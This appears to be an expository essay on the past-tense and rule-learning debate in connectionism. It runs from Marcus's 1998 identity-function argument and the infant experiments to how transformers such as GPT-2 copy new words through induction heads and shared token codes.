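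A network can carry out a rule that nobody wrote into it. In a simple example from Pinker and Prince, every input unit has a connection of weight 1 to the output unit for the same feature, and all other weights are 0. This network copies its input, and so follows the rule "keep the stem as it is". Marcus argued that several supposedly rule-free models contained something similar, sometimes without their designers intending it. A network's success was therefore not evidence against rules until someone had examined how the network worked.

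For this reason he thought the field should ask which design features a network needs to learn the past tense. Asking whether any network can learn it was uninformative, in his view, since some can. His main target was generic networks with little built-in structure, trained by backpropagation. He complained that audiences thought he opposed all networks, however often he said that his results did not apply to more sophisticated designs.

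The survey gives his conclusion moderate support. Twenty-one models are a much better sample than one, but they differed in their coding, training verbs and tasks as well as in how closely they resembled a rule, so comparing them cannot show which feature mattered. A survey of models built by 2001 also could not show which other designs might work. His conclusion was more useful as a prediction that later networks would succeed to the extent that their architecture made it easy to copy arbitrary material from input to output.

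### The task repeated with a modern network

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, gave the same task to a modern network, an encoder-decoder, which is a design developed for machine translation. It joins two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the verb one sound at a time, and the decoder produces the past tense one sound at a time until it gives an end signal. At each step, attention lets the decoder use the encoder's record of the verb. They supplied no phonetic features, so the network had to develop its own code for each sound.

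This design removes the faults of the triples. The network receives sounds in order, so "albal" and "albalbal" are different inputs, and "slit" and "silt" have all their sounds in common. It also produces the word itself, whereas the 1986 model needed a separate procedure to turn active features into a word. The sudden change in vocabulary had already proved unnecessary in 1991, when Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained networks with a hidden layer on a fixed set of verbs and individual irregular verbs still went from correct to incorrect and back. Kirov and Cotterell note that many irregular verbs waver this way in children's speech, each at its own rate, so this pattern fits children better than one general dip.

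Kirov and Cotterell asked whether the network applies the correct changes to new verbs and whether its errors resemble human errors. For modern networks, they answered "absolutely" to the first question and "often" to the second. They also concluded that the new design overcomes most of the 1988 criticisms. The first answer alone refutes the claim that no conventional network can learn to add "-ed" to unfamiliar verbs.

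They deliberately left aside whether the network uses rules, since in their view any system that picks up systematic patterns can be called rule-governed. Pinker and Prince's own test is more informative. The encoder-decoder's structure came from machine translation rather than a theory of English verbs, so it is hard to dismiss the network as a copy of the linguists' rules. Both sides can claim support from the result. The network learned the regular pattern from examples, as the connectionists had hoped, but it also had a mechanism well suited to copying, as Marcus had said it would need, because attention gives the decoder direct access to each sound it has to copy.

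The new design, like the old one, cannot tell "ring" from "wring" because it receives only the sound of a verb. This is a limit of the task, since a person who heard only the sound could not choose between "rang" and "wrung" either. A language model that reads whole sentences can use the spelling and the context.

### Correct answers and human-like answers

The claim about human-like behaviour proved much less secure. In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained Kirov and Cotterell's network several times and compared its treatment of invented verbs with people's. The agreement varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Even when they treated each trained network as one participant and pooled the answers, the result fitted the human data less well than an older rule-based model did. All the networks had learned the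 regular pattern, but they differed on invented verbs, where several answers are possible and accuracy on real verbs does little to predict which one a network will give.

English is also an easy test because its regular ending is by far the most common, at about 80% of the verbs in the 1986 training set. A network that extends the most frequent pattern will therefore look as if it has learned the rule. German plurals can distinguish the two, because German has several plural endings, none of which covers a majority of nouns, and speakers extend even the rare "-s" to new words. In 2020 Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez collected German speakers' plurals for invented nouns and compared them with the output of encoder-decoder networks. The speakers' answers varied a great deal, and they used two of the endings more often when a noun sounded unusual. The networks extended the plural that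 speakers produced most often, but they did not reproduce this variety or the shift toward those two endings for unusual nouns.

The objection about similarity thus returned in a weaker form. The 1988 objection was that a network could not reliably inflect a verb unlike those it had learned. The objection to later networks is that they choose among possible endings for different reasons than people do, which may be true even of a network that inflects such verbs reliably.

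Large language models routinely inflect ordinary English verbs correctly, so invented words are again the more revealing test. In 2025 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, invented adjectives to turn into nouns with either "-ness" or "-ity". They compared its choices with those of two simpler models that had learned from the same text, one by forming rules and the other by analogy with stored words. Both predicted GPT-J's choices equally well where English is regular, but the analogical model did much better where usage varies. GPT-J's choices were also affected by how often particular words appeared in its training text, even for regular forms. This supports Rumelhart and McClelland's idea that rule-like behaviour can arise without a rule, at least for this model and these endings. GPT-J is far weaker than current systems, so the result may not hold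 for them.

The amount of text a network is trained on also matters to the claim that it learns as children do. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, estimate that children hear at most about ten million words a year, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on 300 billion words and word fragments. At that rate, a child would need roughly 30,000 years to hear as much. This gap weakens the case for using the model's ability to inflect verbs to explain how a three-year-old learns to do so, though it doesn't cast doubt on the ability itself.

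The original dispute was about how children learn the past tense, and it remains unresolved. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote 25 years later that it was not clear who had won, although the model's core ideas had spread widely through the study of language. But the lost word order, the sudden change of vocabulary and outputs like "membled" were faults of the 1986 design and its training, and none of them is a reason to expect a modern network to fail.

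## Marcus's 1998 argument from the identity function

The worst faults of the 1986 past-tense model came from its coding scheme and training schedule, so they were weak evidence about other networks. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) looked for a limit that a whole class of networks would share. He was challenging eliminative connectionism, the view that networks explain cognition without implementing rules over symbols. His main example was the identity function, whose output is always the same as its input. The networks then popular in psychology can represent this function with the right weights, but Marcus argued that backpropagation cannot teach them to extend it to unfamiliar items. His argument was therefore about learning, unlike Minsky and Papert's proof about what perceptrons can represent.

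The identity function is an example of what Marcus called a universally quantified one-to-one mapping. Such a mapping applies to every member of a class and has a different output for each input. Adding "-ing" to a verb is another example, and so is inheriting a surname. People who have never seen the name Bfltspk can still infer that Mr Bfltspk's child is a Bfltspk. These mappings are a demanding test because every new input requires a new output, so a learner cannot succeed by memorizing answers or sorting the input into a familiar category.

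### The training space

Marcus treated each input as a list of features that are either on (1) or off (0). The training space consists of every combination of the feature values that occurred in training, so it is usually larger than the set of training inputs. Suppose a network trains on just two strings, 101 and 011. The first and second digits have each taken both values, but the third has always been 1. The training space therefore contains 001 and 111 as well as the two training strings, but no string that ends in 0.

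The boundary of the training space depends on how the inputs are coded as well as on the training data. Berent and Marcus give an example in *No integration without structured representations*, their reply to a 2018 review by the linguist Joe Pater. A network learns to double "ba" into "baba" and "ta" into "tata", and is then tested on "pa" and "xa", where *x* is the last sound of "Bach". If every consonant has its own input unit, both test syllables lie outside the training space. If the units stand for phonetic features instead, "pa" lies inside, because it shares the closed lips of "ba" and the lack of voicing of "ta". "Xa" remains outside, because no training syllable contained a sound made with friction at the back of the mouth.

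New combinations of familiar parts, such as "jump twice", lie inside the training space. Marcus wrote that networks sometimes generalize adequately within that space and sometimes do not, depending on the task, the number of hidden units and other details. His argument is about new parts, so it doesn't show that networks fail at combinatorial generalization.

### Copying a final 1, and "a blicket is a"

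Marcus built a feedforward network with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, and trained it to reproduce strings of ten binary digits. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible strings, it learned them all. He then trained it only on the 512 even numbers, which in binary end in 0, and tested it on odd numbers. Given ten 1s, the network produced nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers did not help.

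In Marcus's informal tests, adults who saw a five-digit version of the problem consistently copied the final 1. He did not call the network's answer wrong. The last output digit had been 0 in every training example, so "copy nine digits, then write 0" fits the data exactly as well as "copy all ten". He objected that people prefer the second rule, so a network that learns the first is a poor model of them.

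He ran a similar test on a simple recurrent network, a design by the psychologist Jeffrey Elman that predicts the next word of a sentence. It had 13 input units and 13 output units, one for each word, and 40 hidden units. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", the network received "a blicket is a". People tend to complete this with "blicket", but the network did not activate that word's output unit, whatever its random starting weights were. In some runs it predicted "rose" or "tulip", and in others it predicted nothing strongly, depending on the starting weights.

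### Training independence

Marcus traced these failures to the formula by which backpropagation changes a weight. For a connection that runs from unit *a* to output unit *j*, the formula is

change in weight = *η* × (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*) × *x*,

where *η* is the learning rate, *t* is the desired output of unit *j*, *o* is its actual output, and *x* is the activation of unit *a*.

The weights between the input and hidden layers follow a similar formula, in which each change is also proportional to the activation of the input unit. If an input unit is always at 0 during training, its outgoing weights keep their random starting values. Marcus called this input independence. In the copying experiment, the last input unit was off in all 512 training strings, so the network learned nothing about what to do when it came on.

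On the output side, the formula contains the desired and actual output of unit *j* but not of any other output unit, a property Marcus called output independence. Each output unit in effect learns its own task, as the 460 output units of the past-tense model did. Nine units learned to copy a digit, while the tenth learned to stay off. Because the tenth unit's desired output was always 0, (*t* − *o*) was always negative, and no adjustment ever raised its incoming weights. All the output units help shape a shared hidden layer, but the tenth unit still had no training example in which it should come on.

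Marcus called the combination of these two properties training independence. Both apply in the "blicket" test, because the word's input unit was never on in training and its output unit was never the correct answer.

Marcus also showed the effect of output independence in a network that at first seemed to generalize well. He trained it on "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan", "Bill loves Mary" and "Bill loves Susan", then gave it "John blickets". It activated "Mary" and "Susan" equally, to about 0.70, as a person might. But after further training on "John blickets Susan" alone, it activated "Susan" more strongly and "Mary" more weakly. Marcus argued that for a person the extra experience would make "John blickets Mary" at least as acceptable as before. The units for the two words had behaved alike only because the words had occurred in the same contexts. This evidence is weaker than the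 copying experiment because Marcus treated the network's prediction as a judgement of grammar. Someone who only ever heard "John blickets Susan" might also expect to hear "Susan" next, while still accepting "Mary" as grammatical.

### Whether more experience would help

Marcus gave two reasons why more training would not help these small networks, although they had seen far less of the world than people have. More examples of the same kind would not change the untrained units, and a network that had learned "an X is an X" for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

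Marcus also found that a network could fail on an item in one task even after training on it in another. He first trained the copying network on all ten digits, including strings that ended in 1, so that every unit was trained. He then trained it to reverse strings, which would turn 11001 into 10011, but used only even numbers. The network did not extend reversal to odd numbers, although it had previously copied them correctly. Likewise, a simple recurrent network trained on "the bee sniffs the blicket" still could not complete "a blicket is a". Marcus concluded that a network can extend a function only to items inside the training space for that function.

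People do not seem to need this. Shown that WXH becomes HXW and HKX becomes XKH, they readily turn SOC into COS, and they can also reverse a row of unfamiliar squiggles. But adults come to this puzzle after years of copying, reversing and rearranging things, whereas Marcus had trained his network on only one other function. His experiment shows that one earlier task was not enough, but it did not test a network trained on a great variety of tasks.

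### How far Marcus took the conclusion

Marcus applied his result to feedforward networks, simple recurrent networks and any other model that trains each connection weight independently. One such model was a 1986 network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned facts about two family trees. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, it got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. The people in those four facts had all appeared in the training facts. A new relative would need a new unit, so the network, unlike a person, could not infer that Abel's sibling is Cain from being told that Cain's sibling is Abel. Marcus did not object to using such networks for tasks that stay inside the training space, and he thought they might be adequate models of some kinds of memory, skill and movement.

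Marcus also discussed several ways around the problem. The most obvious was to use distributed representations, because a new word might then consist entirely of features that had occurred in training. He gave two reasons why this could not be a general solution. Realistic new items often contain some new feature, and a network with a distributed output code cannot always give two answers at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. To output the names of Penny's children, Arthur and Victoria, the network would have to turn on all four units, but the same four units also stand for Penny and Mike.

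Two other proposals did solve the copying task. In one, a single unit whose activation can take any value passes that value to an output unit through a weight of 1. In the other, a control program moves along the string and feeds one digit at a time through a tiny copying network. Marcus accepted that both would copy anything, but he argued that they implemented a symbolic copy instruction and so did not support eliminative connectionism. That is reasonable when a designer sets the crucial weight by hand. It is less convincing when training finds the weight, or when the design was developed for another purpose. Convolutional networks, for example, also apply one small set of weights at every position, but their designers developed that idea for recognizing images.

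Marcus's cautious conclusion was that *current* eliminative models cannot explain how people extend universal rules to arbitrary new items. The weight formula supports this well for models that give each item or feature its own unit. His bolder conclusion was that only a system with innate machinery for manipulating symbols can extend rules in this way. The support for this is much weaker, because he relied on the lack of any known learning algorithm that could do it without presupposing variables, and a single new algorithm could overturn the conclusion. He hoped that his paper would revive interest in networks that implement symbols.

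In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book, Marcus explained more explicitly how the coding of a variable affects what a network learns. If a single unit represents a whole quantity, such as the number of weights on a balance beam, a simple network must follow a rule like *f*(*x*) = *x* or *f*(*x*) = 2*x*, and training selects which one. If many units together represent the quantity, the network can represent identity but will not necessarily learn it. He therefore rejected both the claim that multilayer networks cannot represent rules and the claim that they always contain hidden ones.

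### The infant experiments

The argument also assumes that people extend rules to items that share no relevant features with earlier ones. Adults might do this by deliberate reasoning, which many connectionists were willing to explain with rules. Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999), in *Rule learning by seven-month-old infants*, tested the assumption on babies. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" that followed one pattern, either ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li ti li", or ABB. The infant then heard 12 sentences made of new syllables, half in the familiar pattern and half in the other, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The researchers measured how long each infant looked at a flashing light linked to the loudspeaker, and 15 of 16 infants looked longer for sentences in the unfamiliar pattern.

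Unlike an ABA sentence, an ABB sentence contains an immediate repetition, so the infants might have noticed only that. A further experiment therefore compared AAB with ABB, both of which contain one. The test syllables differed only in phonetic features that had stayed constant during training, so the infants could not have learned anything useful about those features. They still told the patterns apart. The researchers concluded that infants can learn abstract algebraic rules, and that a popular class of simple neural networks could not have made the distinction.

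In their reply, McClelland and Plaut accepted the principle that a network generalizes to a new item only if its representation overlaps with those of earlier items. But they pointed out that this overlap can arise in internal representations that the network learns, so it need not be present in the raw input. They suggested several ways this might happen. The syllables might have differed in loudness, so that training and test sentences shared a contour such as loud–soft–soft. The infants' hearing might encode each sound relative to its neighbours, or register whether a sound repeats a recent one. Ordinary statistical learning could then pick up "same, then different" as easily as any other sequence. McClelland and Plaut did not claim that any of these suggestions was correct.

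Marcus responded to the loudness suggestion by measuring the recordings. The relevant differences were less than one decibel, probably too small to hear. In a follow-up, his group made the second syllable of each test sentence differ from the other two by about 2.5 decibels and also changed its pitch. Five of six infants still looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce at least five out of six about 11% of the time.

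Marcus responded to the suggestion of a built-in detector for repeated sounds by saying that such a detector would itself follow a rule: "Relocating a rule is not tantamount to eliminating it." This counts against a detector that a programmer writes into the model, but it leaves open whether a network could learn one. In the same answer, Marcus wrote that the limit of generalizing only to overlapping items is "not intrinsic to neural networks", since other researchers had built networks with explicit variables that did not have it.

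Marcus raised a related objection to a network that Mark Seidenberg and Elman had trained to recognize the patterns, with feedback on whether each sequence was correct. The program supplying the feedback, or teacher, had to check whether two syllables were the same, so Marcus argued that the rule was hidden there. In *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’*, Seidenberg and Elman (1999) replied that feedback based on a rule does not put a rule into the network. Marcus agreed that the network itself contained no rule, but counted the teacher as part of the system. His objection matters for a model of infants, because nobody tells them which syllables match. It matters less for what a network can learn, because the feedback provides correct answers, not a method for finding them.

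Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin also defended neural networks, but they read too much into a success. They reported that the hidden layer of an existing speech network distinguished the two patterns, and that the network was slightly better at picking out words in the unfamiliar one, at 80% against 75%. Marcus noted that with only four different test sentences and 80 hidden units, some way of separating the patterns was almost bound to exist by chance. Nobody had shown that the difference between 80% and 75% was statistically significant.

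The infant result has become less secure. *ManyBabies 3* (2025) refers to dozens of studies that replicated or extended it. But in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (2022), Geambașu, Spit and colleagues closely repeated the ABA and ABB experiment with 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original recordings, and found no difference in looking time. This weakens the claim that the ability appears by seven months, but has no bearing on Marcus's analysis of networks or on what adults do with "a blicket is a".

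### Equality with random vectors

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, suggested that the debate had gone on so long because researchers on both sides had used codes in which each input unit stands for a particular item or property. For such on-or-off codes, Geiger and colleagues accepted Marcus's result and derived it in the same way. A network trained on red squares and blue circles may handle a red circle, but if no circle appeared in its training, the weights from the "circle" unit are still random.

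They replaced these codes with random vectors. Each item was a list of random numbers, such as 0.31, −0.72 and 0.15, and no single number stood for anything. Every item activated all the input units to some degree, so training on some items adjusted all the weights that a new item would use. In some versions, the researchers pretrained the vectors by adjusting them until a network could answer 3, 5 or 10 arbitrary yes-or-no questions about each item. In all four experiments, the test items differed from the training items.

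| Task | Network | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Are two items the same? | One hidden layer | Over 1,000 examples for near-perfect accuracy |
| Continue a sequence in the pattern ABA | Recurrent | Tens of thousands of examples, counting repeats |
| Are two pairs alike, both "same" or both "different"? | Two hidden layers | Over 20,000 examples, or over 10,000 with pretrained vectors |
| The same task with pairs | The network from the first task, used three times | Above chance with none; near-perfect within 2,000 |

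A simple set of weights can solve the first task whatever items the vectors stand for. The hidden units subtract each number in one vector from the corresponding number in the other, and the output unit adds up the sizes of the differences. If the total is close enough to zero, the answer is "same". Geiger and colleagues worked out these weights by hand to show that a solution exists, and the experiment showed that training could find a solution that worked almost perfectly on new items. A network of this kind also provides the learned detector of sameness that McClelland and Plaut's reply had lacked.

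However, judging sameness is easier than Marcus's task. It has only two possible answers, and both occur throughout training, so output independence is no obstacle. In the copying experiment and the "blicket" test, the network had to produce the new item itself. Of the four experiments, only the one with ABA sequences also requires this. The network was trained on all 380 ABA sequences that 20 items can form, with no incorrect examples. It was then given a new item and had to produce a different item, followed by the new one again.

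An ordinary word-predicting network with one output unit per item would have failed this test for the reason Marcus gave. Geiger and colleagues therefore had the network output a vector, and took the item with the nearest vector as its answer. Every output unit helped produce every item, so a new item didn't depend on an untrained unit. The best results used vectors of only two numbers. This is close to the single-unit solution that Marcus had dismissed as a copy instruction, except that the network learned the weights in training.

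The results have several limits. The networks needed far more examples than people do. Infants in such experiments hear dozens or hundreds, while the recurrent network needed tens of thousands, and pretraining the vectors did not speed up its learning. The published figures are averages over 20 runs with the best settings found in a wide search, so they are weak evidence of how a typical network would perform. In the last experiment, the researchers arranged the three copies of the equality network in the right order, so the network did not have to discover that structure. All the tasks concern exact identity, so two different photographs of the same apple would count as different.

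Geiger and colleagues also proved that no network of the type they used for judging sameness can be perfect. Its outputs change continuously with its inputs, so if it classifies an item as the same as itself, it must also classify some pair of different but extremely similar items as "same". For any finite set of items, though, some choice of weights gets every pair right. Marcus had already argued that limits of this sort cannot settle the dispute between the two sides, since a computer that can only store numbers up to 2⁶⁴ cannot copy 2⁶⁴ + 1.

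### Refutation or narrower scope

These experiments do not refute Marcus's analysis of the weight formula. Geiger and colleagues chose a code in which new items switch on only input units that had been on at some point in training, so the network never had to use a unit that had always been off. They did disprove the assumption that new items must fall outside the training space.

Marcus had anticipated this way around his argument, but neither of his objections to distributed codes applies here. Random vectors contain no feature that occurs only in new items, and the network never has to give two answers at once. He had also warned that if a network succeeded only because of a carefully chosen code, its success should be attributed to the code. Random vectors are not carefully chosen, but the experimenters did give each item a fixed vector, which assumes that the network can already recognize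 the item reliably.

Marcus's bolder conclusion has less support. The ABA network had no built-in variables or copy operation and still learned to repeat new items. A defender of symbols can say that training created a copy operation inside the network, but if training can do that, the operation need not be innate. Geiger and colleagues accept that trained networks may contain something that functions as a symbol, and they regard the remaining disagreement as largely about words.

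Berent and Marcus had proposed a stricter standard. A network that has acquired a rule should apply it "across the board", to any member of the category, however unlike the training items. They asked researchers to report which new items a network can handle, not only whether it can handle some. The equality experiments partly meet this standard, since their test items were not designed to resemble the training items, but they do not test vectors from a quite different range of numbers. Berent and Marcus also admitted that there was little evidence that people generalize without limit. Linguists had mostly relied on their own considered judgements, and only a handful of experiments supported the claim for real-time language use.

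In the same reply, they defined the training space more loosely. They counted a 2018 experiment, in which networks could not carry out the command "jump around right", among the failures outside it. Each of those words had occurred in training, so the command lies inside the training space by the 1998 definition. It lies outside only in the looser sense applied to the string-reversal experiment, because "right" had never appeared together with "around". Marcus's formula does not predict that failure, since the input unit for "right" had been active in training and its weights had changed. Failures on new combinations of familiar words therefore need a different explanation.

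## Whether the 1998 argument covers GPT-2 and other transformers

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages. GPT-2 wrote fluent English, with verbs that agreed with their subjects and correct irregular forms. In an article that September, Marcus cited a passage that GPT-2 had continued in a way that defied common sense. He argued that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has no direct way of handling compositionality, meaning the building of a phrase's meaning from the meanings of its words. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, a 2018 essay for the magazine Nautilus, he had written that his 1998 experiments "continue to hold validity to this day".

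The blogger nostalgebraist replied that Marcus, in his own 2001 book, had opposed only networks with little built-in structure and had urged researchers to try different designs. They had done so, and the transformer was one result. Marcus had also written that a network can implement rules without its designers intending it, so GPT-2's lack of a direct mechanism did not rule out an indirect one. Nostalgebraist concluded that either GPT-2 has whatever compositionality fluent writing requires, or fluent writing requires less of it than scholars had assumed.

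That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how much GPT-2 can do, because we can't tell from fluent prose which combinations were new to the network. About a year later, nostalgebraist also admitted overstating the similarity between transformers and what Marcus had called for. Marcus had wanted designers to build in much human knowledge, and the transformer's designers had not intended its structure to express any. Two OpenAI studies from 2020 had also made it seem less likely that transformers are specially suited to language. The first suggested that older recurrent networks might match GPT-2 if they had far more data and computing power, and the second found that transformers behave much the same way on images, video and mathematics.

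Whether Marcus's 1998 argument applies to GPT-2 depends on whether the argument's premises are true of a transformer, not on what he hoped for in 2001.

### Checking the premises

Marcus assumed that a new word activates an input unit, or at least a feature, that was never active in training. GPT-2 reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which includes common words, fragments of words and every possible byte, so it can spell any written word. "Blicket" might enter as "bl" and "icket", which both occur in other words. The new word would then be a new combination of familiar parts and lie inside the training space. Marcus's two objections to distributed codes do not apply, because no written word contains a new byte and GPT-2's output layer has one unit per token, which lets it give two answers at once, such as "Arthur" and "Victoria".

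Input independence holds only at the first step. GPT-2 stores a list of numbers for each token (768 numbers in the smallest version), and reading other tokens does not teach the network which numbers to store for "bl". But all these lists then pass through the same weights, so training on "rose" and "tulip" changes what the network does with "blicket".

Output independence no longer holds exactly. GPT-2 gives each token *j* a score *s*ⱼ and turns the scores into probabilities:

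*p*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)).

The error for token *j* is *t*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ, where *t*ⱼ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Since *p*ⱼ depends on every other token's score, the output units affect one another's training, but this only makes tokens compete and does not transfer a skill from one to another. It matters more that GPT-2 uses the same list of numbers to read a token and to write it, so what it learns from reading a token also changes how it produces that token. The 1998 networks had separate weights for reading and writing.

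Finally, Marcus's copying network had separate weights for each digit, so learning to copy nine digits did not help it copy the tenth. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so one trained on even numbers could copy a final 1, but it might not. GPT-2 also learns a list of numbers for each position, and it could use these to learn "always end in 0". The old problem remains for any position beyond the longest training text, because its list would be as untrained as Marcus's tenth digit.

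Backpropagation still computes a separate adjustment for each of GPT-2's weights, so GPT-2 fits Marcus's description of the older class of networks. But the 1998 networks failed because particular units got no relevant training, and GPT-2 largely avoids this problem because it uses word fragments and shared weights. The argument therefore does not show that GPT-2 must fail where they did.

### How a transformer can complete "a blicket is a"

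A transformer can also copy a word from earlier in the text. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. In 2021 and 2022 researchers at Anthropic described a copying circuit that uses two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer looks one position back and adds a tag to each token that records what came before it:

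| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | bl | icket | is | a |
| Tag | none | after "a" | after "bl" | after "icket" | after "is" |

The induction head, in the later layer, takes the current token, which is the "a" in position 5, and searches for an earlier position with the tag "after 'a'". It finds position 2 and raises the score of the token there, so the network writes "bl". With "bl" as the current token, the head finds the tag "after 'bl'" in position 3, and the network writes "icket". None of this requires the network to have seen the word "blicket" in training. The network needs only to have learned to match and copy tokens in general, and to have seen the two fragments often enough to read and write them.

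Researchers test whether models rely on these heads by switching them off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that doing so made models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fall to chance at predicting artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested the ability to copy random tokens. Removing five known induction heads eliminated only 60.8% of that ability, while removing the larger group that includes them eliminated nearly all of it. The result for the larger group held in six models, including the smallest GPT-2.

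The copying circuit is less simple in practice than in the diagram. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined, but removing the feedforward units in the same layer hurt copying at least as much as removing the top head. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found that standard models get worse at repeating a random sequence as the distance between the two copies grows, even within the length of text they were trained on.

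Transformers learn this circuit during training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how it forms in a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that training changes the weights along only 19 independent directions, however many weights there are, and found that three of these account for the appearance of the induction head. For language models trained on real text, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes when and why such heads form as an open question.

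A network that completes Marcus's sentence this way has learned that whatever followed a token last time is likely to follow it again, not the rule "an X is an X". After "a blicket is a blicket", the same circuit would predict "is". Given "the blicket is a", it would have no earlier "a" to match, so it could not complete the sentence. Marcus's sentence is therefore a weak test of rule learning, although it was hard for the networks of 1998. Other heads contribute more when a model learns a task from a few examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing function-vector heads, which pass on a compressed description of the task, harms such learning more than removing induction heads.

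### A pattern that simple copying cannot continue

The ABA and ABB patterns from the infant experiments make a better test. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks to continue sequences such as "dog cup dog pen hat". The first three words follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "pen". For "dog cup cup pen hat", which follows ABB, the answer is "hat". The last word of each sequence has not occurred earlier in it, so an induction head has nothing to match. The network has to work out the pattern from the first three words and apply it to the next two.

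A transformer with the design of the smallest GPT-2 learned the task. Li and Webb found three heads in its first layer that attend from the third word to the earlier word it repeats. The output of these heads was much the same for all ABA sequences, whatever the words, and different for ABB sequences. To test whether the network used this signal, they changed its internal activity at the third word by subtracting the average for one pattern and adding the average for the other. If the network relies on an abstract code for the pattern, its answer should switch from "pen" to "hat".

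How often the answer switched depended on how varied the training data was. It almost never switched in networks trained on 200 sequences, which also failed on new sequences, and it always switched in networks trained on 100,000 or more. With a vocabulary of 100 words and only two patterns, the networks answered new sequences correctly, but their answers switched just 5% of the time, so they had apparently found another method. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the figure to 95%. Networks can therefore reach high accuracy on new combinations through quite different mechanisms.

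Li and Webb also tested familiar words in an unfamiliar role, which Marcus's "blicket" network had failed to handle. In one condition, half the words appeared only as A during training and half only as B, and the test reversed these roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with much larger vocabularies succeeded. This is strong evidence against Marcus's claim that experience with other words cannot help, although their test differed from his in that every word had already occurred in the same task.

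Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer one at a time, then replaced it with a feedforward network that had no attention. Surprisingly, that network also learned the task, and its answers switched every time in all five training runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb concluded that varied data matters more than architecture, which fits nostalgebraist's second thoughts better than the original reply to Marcus.

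But the feedforward network differed from the kind Marcus had studied because it used the same list of numbers for a word in every position, and used that list again to produce the answer. The modified transformers all kept this feature too. This feature bears most directly on training independence, so the experiment shows that attention is unnecessary for this task, but not that a 1998 design would have succeeded with better data.

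### Words that are missing from training

All the words in those experiments occurred in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) examines the harder case of symbols that did not occur in training. It proves that ordinary feedforward networks cannot learn to judge whether two unseen symbols are the same, however much training data they get. To such a network, "CC" is no more like "AA" than "CD" is. A transformer compares the symbols within each input with one another, so it can pick up that "AA" and "CC" both contain a match and "CD" does not. The paper also proves that a one-layer transformer in which training adjusts only the final layer will generalize to unseen symbols on a large family of such tasks, if it is wide enough and has enough varied data. In the paper's experiments, transformers needed a lot of data even for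 simple tasks.

The proof applies to tasks with a numerical answer, such as 1 for "same" and −1 for "different". The old difficulty returns if the network must write the unseen symbol itself, though a network can sometimes copy a new word. Suppose a network codes "rose" as (1, 0) and "tulip" as (0, 1). It scores each possible answer by multiplying its output by the word's code, number by number, and adding the results. Training on these two words teaches it to pass both numbers on. Given the unseen word "blicket", coded as (0.6, 0.8), it passes on (0.6, 0.8). This output scores 1.0 for "blicket", 0.8 for "tulip" and 0.6 for "rose", so the network copies the new word correctly.

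When the three words are instead coded as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), training on "rose" and "tulip" teaches the network to pass on only the first two numbers. If the weight for the third number starts at zero, "blicket" comes out as (0, 0, 0) and scores zero for every word. This is a one-hot code, the case Marcus described. Long random codes behave almost the same way, because each new code overlaps very little with the old ones. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the longer the codes are, the less early training helps a single attention layer copy an unseen symbol. This may also be why the ABA network of Geiger and colleagues did best with codes of only two numbers.

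GPT-2 is far from that extreme because it represents each of its roughly 50,000 tokens with at least 768 numbers. With so many trained codes, any new one will overlap with a large number of them. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that a transformer can copy unseen symbols if each head is given one trainable number that controls how much of its input it passes on unchanged. Some heads in the trained GPT-2 had already learned to do something similar without the added number.

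A few tokens in real models come close to being unseen. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat certain strings. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user, one model answered "distribute". The likely cause is that the name was common enough in the text used to choose the tokens to become one, but was almost absent from the text used to train the model. Marcus's analysis fits this case well. The model had hardly any training on the token as an input, and because the token was almost never the right output, training kept lowering its score.

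The fault persisted after those models, and in 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo found undertrained tokens in many of the wide range of language models they searched. Their search does not show how common the fault is in the strongest models of 2026. Developers can fix it simply by removing such a token from the vocabulary, after which the model reads the same string as several familiar fragments. The fault therefore confirms Marcus's account of untrained units but is little evidence about whether transformers can handle new words in general.

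### Whether success would confirm Marcus's view

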